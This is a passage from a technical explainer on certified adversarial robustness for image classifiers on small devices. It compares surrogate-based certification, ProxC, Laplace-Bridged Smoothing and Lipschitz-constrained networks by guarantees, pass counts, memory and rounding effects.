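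The paper's results suggest that the collapse came more from the starting weights than from the Jensen–Shannon loss, which is the cause the paper gives. Starting the same method from the base classifier instead of random weights reduced its offset on CIFAR-100 from 0.98 to 0.42. When RRISE started from random weights, its offset on the same dataset was 0.73, also too large to certify anything.

### Spreading the preparation over many devices

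RRISE moves the sampling from the device to a server. For CIFAR-10, the server runs 10,000 passes on each of 50,000 training images, or 500 million passes in total. Each certificate then takes 9,999 fewer passes than a 10,000-pass vote, so the savings equal the server's passes after about 50,000 certificates. The figure is about 60,000 for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet, because those training sets have 60,000 and 100,000 images.

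The break-even point comes later for a device that would otherwise use fewer passes. It is about 500,000 certificates if the alternative is the 1,000-pass vote suggested for the Pi. A single Pi certifying one image a minute would take almost a year to reach that total, but each Pi in a fleet of 10,000 would need to produce only 50 certificates.

This count treats all passes as equal, although a pass on a server is much faster and uses no battery. At the 0.1 ms per pass that Lin and colleagues measured on an A100, 500 million passes would take about 14 hours. The devices start saving time and energy with their first certificate.

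The developer could probably also prepare the surrogate with far less sampling. Using 500 passes per training image instead of 10,000 left the reported CIFAR-10 accuracy almost unchanged, at 70.38%. That takes 25 million passes, or about 40 minutes on an A100. Calibrating on 1,000 images with 10,000 passes each would add 10 million. Compared with 1,000-pass voting, the fleet would save as many passes as this preparation used after about 35,000 certificates. The developer has to repeat the preparation whenever the base classifier changes.

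### An attacker who has the surrogate's weights

The guarantee in *RRISE* assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not cover images altered by an attacker. Someone who has unpacked the app can use the surrogate's gradient to change an image's pixels until the surrogate gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99. The calibration does not limit the surrogate's error on such an image. With the CIFAR-10 offset of 0.02, the device would certify the wrong class with a radius of about 0.94 at σ = 0.5.

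A valid certificate for the clean image shows that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the radius and that the surrogate agrees with it at the centre, but the surrogate may give a different answer at any other point. If the device receives a perturbed image and runs only the surrogate, the certificate does not cover the resulting prediction.

Attacking the surrogate is also easier than attacking a vote. The attacker has one network to fool and no noise to average over, and a perturbation that works once will work every time, on every device with the same surrogate. Training on noisy images may make the base classifier, and hence the surrogate, somewhat harder to fool, but no proof guarantees this. *RRISE* used unperturbed test images in its experiments. It recommends monitoring or recalibration if the inputs change over time, but neither would stop an attacker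 who perturbs a single image.

A surrogate can still save passes safely if the device issues certificates only after a vote. For example, the device could skip the vote when the surrogate predicts that the image will not qualify, and otherwise hold an ordinary vote with fresh noise. Fooling the surrogate could then cause an unnecessary vote or a missing certificate, but not a false one. This approach would save little on images that qualify.

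### Adding one noisy copy with ProxC

Zargarbashi and colleagues designed ProxC to work on perturbed images, and it requires no new network. The device chooses a label by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the image, runs the base classifier on one more copy, and approves the image if the classifier's confidence in that label exceeds a threshold λ.

A false approval occurs when the device approves an image whose label an attacker has changed. ProxC keeps the average rate of false approvals at or below α, usually 5%, even if an attacker who knows the weights but not the noise perturbs every image by up to r.

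The developer sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred clean images of the kind the device will receive. They need no labels.
2. Certify each one at radius r in the ordinary way, with about 2,000 passes. If this succeeds, no perturbation of that size can change the label, so the image cannot lead to a false approval.
3. For each image that fails, draw one noisy copy and record the base classifier's confidence.
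4. Choose the lowest λ that approves few enough of these failed images.

If there are n images in total and λ approves k of the failed ones, "few enough" means

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

The right-hand side is below α because the calibration images are clean, and an attacker can raise the chance of approval. The noise in the copy limits this increase. For any one image, the chance that a fresh noisy copy is approved behaves like a vote share, so the argument behind the certified radius applies to it. A perturbation of length r can raise a chance of β to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). Because this function is concave in β, the limit also holds for the average over all images. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, an average of 0.41% on clean images can rise to at most 5% under attack. RRISE draws no noise on the device, so this limit does not apply to it.

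The correction becomes severe as the radius grows. With 500 calibration images at σ = 0.5, λ may approve up to 12 of the failed images for a radius of 0.14, but only one for a radius of 0.5. A radius of 0.75 would require about 1,200 calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, so ProxC approved nothing at that radius.

The proof assumes that the label is the smoothed classifier's true answer, but the device only estimates that answer from 50 passes. If an attacker pushes an image close to a tie, the 50-pass vote may return the wrong label. The device could reduce this risk by abstaining unless at least 37 of the 50 passes agree, as the ordinary prediction test requires at a failure probability of 0.001.

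### What ProxC certifies on ImageNet

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 from Cohen and colleagues, at σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. The table gives the certified ratio, the share of images certified whether or not the predicted class is correct. In fallback mode, the device runs the ordinary certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image.

| Radius | Ordinary certificate, 2,000 passes | ProxC, 51 passes | Average passes in fallback mode |
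|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | – |

The paper reports a speed-up of 1,950 times at radius 0.14, because the approval takes one pass instead of 1,950. The speed-up is 39 times if the 50 passes that choose the label are included. In fallback mode, the speed-up is 2.4 times at radius 0.14 and 1.3 times at 0.5. The fallback certified 72.35% of images at radius 0.14, slightly more than the ordinary certificate, because ProxC approved some images that the ordinary certificate rejects. The overall guarantee is therefore still marginal.

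An ordinary vote can confirm such small radii with far fewer than 2,000 passes. At a failure probability α of 0.001, 14 passes are enough for a radius of 0.14 if they all agree. The 50 passes that ProxC uses to choose the label could therefore certify many images by themselves. If the device halves α so that it can use the same passes to choose the class and count the votes, the class needs 42 of the 50 votes for a radius of 0.14 and 45 for a radius of 0.25.

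An image has an even chance of reaching those counts if its true radius is about 0.48 or 0.61, respectively. Judging by the table's results for ordinary smoothing, about 55% of images would qualify at radius 0.14 and 50% at radius 0.25. ProxC approves about as many images or slightly fewer, with a marginal guarantee of 5% instead of a pointwise one of 0.001. At radius 0.5, all 50 passes would have to agree, and roughly a third of images would probably qualify. This calculation suggests that ordinary smoothing can work with an acceptable number of passes when the device only has to confirm a small, fixed radius, although Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude from their own tests that it cannot.

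Two variants of ProxC change this comparison. ProxC-H does more work during calibration, with 20,000 passes per image, and none on the device. It calculates the effect of an attack separately for each calibration image, which is less pessimistic than applying the limit to the average. With a vision transformer and a denoiser, it certified 49.8% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 37.5% for the basic version and 68.4% for the ordinary certificate. At radius 0.75, it certified 38.9%, while the basic version certified none.

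ProxC-A uses a single noisy copy for both the label and the approval, so it needs one pass in total. Because this makes the label random, ProxC-A has a different guarantee, which limits how often the device approves a label that differs from the base classifier's prediction on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 images that an attack had perturbed by up to 0.12, ProxC-A certified 39.5%, and 2.7% of all images were false approvals. For perturbations of up to 0.5, the figures were 11.1% and 0.35%.

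ProxC can also work with other kinds of noise, which matters for text filters such as the one defeated by inserted spaces. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on a news-topic classifier, making the noisy copies by deleting words or word fragments at random. ProxC certified 70.7% of texts against one inserted fragment and 45.2% against two. The ordinary certificate certified 89.3% and 77.9%, even though it also covers deletions and substitutions.

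### What a 5% marginal guarantee permits

Suppose a gate camera classifies 10,000 vehicles, and an attacker perturbs every image by up to the chosen radius. ProxC with α = 5% allows an average of 500 false approvals, and they need not be spread evenly. If 500 of the vehicles are ambulances, the attacker could get every ambulance approved under the wrong label without exceeding the 5% limit. With an ordinary certificate at α = 0.001, each ambulance would have at most a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate.

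The 5% is also a share of all images, not of approved ones. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, where ProxC approved 29% of images, up to about one approval in six could be false without breaking the guarantee. The measured rates were much lower. Of the clean ImageNet images, ProxC approved 0.26% that the ordinary certificate had rejected. In attacks on CIFAR-10, the average false approval rate stayed below 2% at every radius.

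In practice, ProxC's wrong approvals are somewhat concentrated in certain classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the ordinary certificate had rejected 12% of the clean cat and deer images that ProxC approved, but about 4% of the ship and horse images. The developer can set a separate threshold for each class, but this requires more calibration images.

An attacker who can choose the target has a further advantage, because the average holds only when clean images arrive as they normally would. Someone who has the weights and wants to unlock a particular phone can search for a face that ProxC tends to approve wrongly. If the first attempt fails, they can submit the same image again and get a new draw of noise. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but the guarantee would still not bound the chance of approval for the chosen face.

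The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as images, so a particular set can produce a threshold with a higher rate, which affects every phone that uses it. In 500 trials at radius 0.12, each with a different set of 500 calibration images, the rate on clean images averaged 2.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points. A developer who ships the same λ to every phone should therefore calibrate it on several thousand images.

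Devices in different places may need their own thresholds, since a camera records different images at night than in daylight. Recalibrating with 500 local images and 2,000 passes per image would take the Pi about two hours. The images have to be clean, so the device should not collect them while an attacker can influence what it records.

### ProxC on the Raspberry Pi

The next table shows these methods applied to the running example. The ProxC figures come from a ResNet-110, so SqueezeNet might do worse. The ProxC-A figure is for images under attack, while the others are for unperturbed images.

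| Method | Passes | Time on the Pi | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 1,000 | 6.9 s | 42% (estimated) | 0.1%, pointwise |
| Ordinary vote | 40 | 0.28 s | 22% (estimated) | 0.1%, pointwise |
| ProxC | 51 | 0.35 s | 16.5% | 5%, marginal |
| ProxC-A | 1 | 0.007 s | 10% | 5%, marginal |

The 40-pass vote is faster than ProxC, probably certifies more images, and has the stronger guarantee. At 30 frames per second, the Pi can run only four passes per frame, so ProxC-A is the only one of these options that could keep up with a camera. It might suit monitoring how many of a camera's images are robust, where an occasional false approval does little harm. A door lock has enough time to run the 40-pass vote, and it should not rely on a guarantee that an attacker can get around by choosing the right face.

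## Certifying without any sampling

Two methods certify an image without running the network on noisy copies. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing estimates the result of the vote from the clean image and the network's gradients, which takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi 4. Its certificates are not sound, because for most CIFAR-10 images its claimed lower bound on the top-class probability is far above the value that direct sampling finds. Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant provide a sound guarantee from a single pass, with no failure probability. But they certify fewer ImageNet images than smoothing does, and the best of them are much larger than the networks that small devices usually run.

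### Estimating the vote from gradients

A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and the highest score wins. If a network were linear, Gaussian noise in the pixels would produce Gaussian noise in the scores, and no one would need to sample. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, treats the network as if it were linear around the clean image:

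1. Run the network on the clean image to get the scores, and compute how fast each score changes with each pixel.
2. Work out how much each score would vary under the noise if those rates of change held everywhere. Add an allowance for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. Fit a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of class probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from it, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius as usual.

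Drawing a list of ten numbers takes far less work than running a network. The table gives the times Lin and colleagues measured, with the speed-ups over 100,000 ordinary passes. The last two columns add the number of ordinary passes that would take as long and the largest radius those passes can soundly certify at α = 0.001.

| Device and network | Time | Speed-up | Ordinary passes in that time | Largest sound radius |
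|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 1.4 s | 494× | 200 | 1.8σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 0.9 s | 267× | 375 | 2.1σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 2.8 s | 33× | 3,000 | 2.8σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 1.2 s | 28× | 3,600 | 2.9σ |

The speed-ups are much smaller when the comparison uses a sensible number of passes. On the Pi, the method takes about as long as 200 ordinary passes, which makes it about five times faster than a 1,000-pass certificate and five times slower than a 40-pass one. In the running example, 200 ordinary passes confirm a radius of 0.5 if at least 184 return the same class. By the estimate used in earlier sections, that would certify about 37% of CIFAR-10 images.

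The method also needs gradients, which neither TensorFlow Lite nor an integer-only network can provide. A phone or microcontroller would therefore need a second, floating-point version of the network and enough memory to hold the intermediate values needed to compute gradients.

### Why its lower bound is not a lower bound

The confidence bound in step 4 accounts for random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the possibility that the distribution is wrong. Drawing more lists brings the bound closer to the leading class's probability under that distribution, which may be far from p_A.

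Lin and colleagues' own results show how far. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, for a ResNet-110 trained without noise.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, 100,000 passes | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

With 100,000 passes, direct sampling almost always certifies an image at radius 0 if the correct class has a true share of at least 51%. It certified only 8.4% of images, so the true share must be lower than that for roughly nine images in ten. A radius of 1.0 at this noise level requires a share of at least 97.7%, and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gives a lower bound that high for 75.2% of images. Its lower bound is therefore at least 97.7% for about two thirds of the test set when the true share is below about 51%. A valid bound at this setting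 would be too high for at most about one image in a thousand.

Part of the error comes from treating the network as linear. That approximation is good for small perturbations, but at σ = 0.5 the noise has a typical length of 28, about the same as a CIFAR-10 image.

The Dirichlet fit can introduce an even larger error. With K classes, scores μ_k and score variances v_k, its parameters are

a_k = (1/v_k) × (1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) Σ e^(−μ_l)),

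where the sum runs over all classes l. The average probability that the distribution gives class k is a_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. If more noise multiplies every variance by ten, every parameter falls to a tenth and the average probabilities stay exactly the same. The fit therefore barely registers the noise that it is supposed to account for.

Suppose the top class leads nine equally scored classes by 10 points, and noise makes each score vary independently with a standard deviation of 50. The top class would then have the highest score only about 13% of the time. But the fitted Dirichlet distribution puts it first in more than 99% of draws, which would certify a radius of about 1.3 at σ = 0.5.

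These numbers are realistic for a network trained without noise. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary ResNet-56 whose lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image disappears within a distance of about 0.07. If the lead kept changing at that rate, noise at σ = 0.5 would give it a standard deviation of about 73, close to the 71 in the example above.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the fitted Dirichlet distribution and the one that Gaussian scores would produce. The bound applies only when the variances of the scores are small, includes a constant that the method never calculates, and does not cover the linear approximation. The certificate is not sound because the method does not subtract a bound on the total error from its estimate of p_A.

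Another problem with the proof is that it relies on a Dirichlet distribution that matches both the average probabilities and all their variances and correlations. In general no such distribution exists, because once the averages are fixed, a Dirichlet distribution has only one adjustable number left.

### The case for the method

Lin and colleagues have good reason to want an alternative, since it would spare developers the noise training that ordinary smoothing needs in practice and the resulting loss of accuracy. In their tests, ordinary smoothing with noise training was correct and certified on 63.4% of images at radius 0, compared with 85.4% for their method without it. They got similar results with two other network designs and on both small devices. They regard small score variance as a standard assumption in this kind of analysis, and argue that it holds in the cases that matter most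 for certification.

The same formula produced all the results, so their consistency does not validate the bound. The experiment with noise-trained networks is more informative. Noise training greatly improves the results of direct sampling, but it slightly lowered those of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Lin and colleagues suggest that it brings the class scores closer together and makes the approximation less accurate. This fits the formula above, which depends heavily on the size of the lead and hardly at all on how much of the lead remains when noise is added.

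The smoothing theorem does not justify treating the radius as a statement about the method's own answer instead of the vote. The theorem applies to one fixed classifier averaged over noise, and this method builds a different linear approximation for every image. The method's answer is also usually the class with the highest score on the image it receives, so a perturbation that changes the ordinary network's answer will usually change this method's answer too. The ResNet-56 in the example above changed its answer within 0.07, far inside a radius of 1.0. Lin and colleagues do not report searching for adversarial perturbations within their certified radii, which would have tested the claim directly.

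### Deriving a radius from the margin

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a network's scores have a known constant L, and the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M. A perturbation of length d can move the list of scores by a distance of at most Ld. The lead shrinks fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount, Ld/√2 each, so it shrinks by at most √2Ld. The answer cannot change while this is less than M, which gives a certified radius of

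R = M / (√2L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.71 certifies a radius of 0.5. The device runs the network once, subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, and compares the result with a stored number.

This guarantee is pointwise and deterministic. The device needs no secret noise, and every image takes the same time, so an attacker cannot prolong the computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more passes. The argument about passes is weaker for a device that confirms a fixed radius, because reducing that rate a thousandfold only doubles the minimum number of passes.

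Smoothing uses the same principle. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is therefore the shortest distance over which that quantity could fall to zero. Adding noise gives any network a known Lipschitz constant, but the device can then only estimate the smoothed function by sampling.

Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but it is too large to be useful. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit on the whole network's constant, and in a normally trained network this product is very large. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's *spectral norm*, the most it can stretch any vector. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve length exactly. Training also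 has to reward large margins, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero.

A developer can apply smoothing to an existing model, but certifying without sampling requires training a new one with a special design. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet certified a transformer this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

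### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Research on these networks usually reports results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Hu and colleagues give these figures for ImageNet.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
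| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At the same radius, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.08% of ImageNet images correctly using ordinary smoothing with 2,000 passes of a ResNet. Their failure probability was apparently 5% instead of the usual 0.1%. They compared their result only with LiResNet's 35.0%. LipNeXt, which has about 40 times as many weights as LiResNet, has since narrowed the gap with smoothing from 21 points to 15. At radius 1.0, a LipNeXt trained for that radius certified 22.4%, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues' smoothing in 2019.

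The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which Hu and colleagues compared with LipNeXt and older designs.

| Network | Weights | Unperturbed | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-20 (2022) | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
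| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, with generated training images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |

Making LipNeXt four times larger improved its accuracy on unperturbed images but reduced its certified accuracy at radius 0.42. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. Adding generated images to the training set helped more than enlarging the model, and it adds no computation on the device.

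Extending these trends to the running example's radius of 0.5 gives a certified accuracy of about 39% for the smaller LipNeXt and 47% for the network trained with generated images, compared with the estimate of 42% for SqueezeNet with 1,000 noisy passes. The Lipschitz networks correctly classify 81% to 87% of unperturbed images, compared with about 69% for a network trained with noise at σ = 0.5.

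### Memory and running time

The networks in that table are far larger than SqueezeNet, which has about a million weights. LipNeXt's 64 million weights take 256 MB as 32-bit numbers, which a phone or a Pi can store. The two-billion-weight version would need 8 GB, or 4 GB in 16-bit numbers, and both are more than the 3.7 GB on Lin and colleagues' Pi. Even LOT-20 would take 18 MB in 8-bit numbers, about ten times the permanent storage of a typical microcontroller.

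A single pass through such a network may still be slow. LipNeXt uses nearly every weight once at each position on a grid covering the image. If the grid were 8 by 8, the smaller version would need about 4 billion multiplications and as many additions per image. A Pi 4 can do at most around 50 billion such operations per second, so one pass would take at least 0.17 seconds, about as long as 25 passes of SqueezeNet. Real software would probably take several times longer. That would still be much faster than a 1,000-pass certificate, but it might not be faster than a 40-pass one. Published timings of these networks on phones or single-board computers are hard to find.

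The layer design also affects the running time. Many designs convert ordinary weights into orthogonal ones, which the developer can do once and store the result. Brau and colleagues note two exceptions. SOC, a design from 2021, approximates each layer with a series of convolutions that it must repeat for every image. BRONet and LOT compute a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer. Hu and colleagues add that BRONet's use of complex numbers increases the memory and computation needed for training. LipNeXt uses only matrix multiplications, shifts of the image grid and simple operations such as absolute values, which should suit a phone's accelerator better. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) systematically compares the older designs by memory, speed and certified accuracy.

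Much smaller networks can work on easier tasks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested networks made only of fully connected layers. One of them certified 95.4% of handwritten digits correctly at radius 0.3. It appears to be the smallest network tested, which has 216,000 weights. These take up 0.9 MB as 32-bit numbers and would fit in the storage of some microcontrollers. The same type of network certified 35.95% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.14, about half BRONet's percentage.

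### Checking the constant

The certificate is only as reliable as the value of L. Some software estimates the spectral norm by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector grows. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above.

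Errors of this kind have occurred in practice. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how rounding made an earlier certifier calculate a Lipschitz constant L of zero for a network with tiny weights. With L = 0, any positive margin certifies an unlimited radius. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative calculation can fail to produce orthogonal matrices, and they cite earlier work that found a similar problem in SOC.

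A developer can measure the norms of the final matrices once, on a server, and use the measured values. Small deviations then reduce the radii only slightly. If each of 64 matrices in a network stretched vectors by up to 0.1% too much, L would be at most 1.066 and the radii would shrink by about 6%.

### Why 8-bit numbers are a problem

Rounding affects Lipschitz certificates more than it affects smoothing. A network that rounds its values is no longer a Lipschitz function, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can move a value from one rounding step to the next. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the unrounded network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores, both for the received image and for every image within the radius. The margin has to cover both the change allowed by the Lipschitz constant and the rounding error.

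For 32-bit floating-point numbers, this lowered certified accuracy on the digits only slightly, from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when Murray measured part of the rounding error with a more precise run of the network. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 6 to 14 milliseconds on a laptop processor. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the method certified nothing.

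These losses reflect worst-case limits, and rounding rarely does so much harm in practice. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained 32-bit networks, using the usual radii and ordinary 8-bit images, and found none. But a dishonest developer can create false certificates. Murray added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted it in the last layer, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The altered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the search found adversarial images for 370 of the test images that a formally verified certifier had approved.

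Rounding steps are much coarser in 8-bit integers. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues warn that a network verified in floating point can become vulnerable after quantization (*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, 2022). Keeping every layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 helps because later layers then cannot enlarge an earlier rounding error. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) used this idea to make quantized networks as resistant to attacks as full-precision ones, but tested them with attacks and provided no certificates.

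A rough calculation shows why a certificate is harder. A LipNeXt layer with 1,024 values at each of 64 positions produces 65,536 values. If they lie between −1 and 1, storing them in 8 bits can change each one by up to 1/256, so the combined error after one layer can have a length of up to 1.0, twice the running example's radius. With 16-bit integers, the limit is about 0.004 per layer, or 0.125 over 32 layers. Because this error can affect both the clean and the perturbed image, it would reduce every certified radius by 0.25. The true errors would usually be far smaller, since they partly cancel, but a deterministic certificate has to allow for the worst case.

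Smoothing avoids this problem because its votes come from the 8-bit network itself. On the Pi, which has floating-point hardware, a Lipschitz network is a realistic alternative if the developer can train one from scratch. For CIFAR-10 images on an integer-only microcontroller, ordinary smoothing with a few dozen passes is the more practical way to get a sound certificate.
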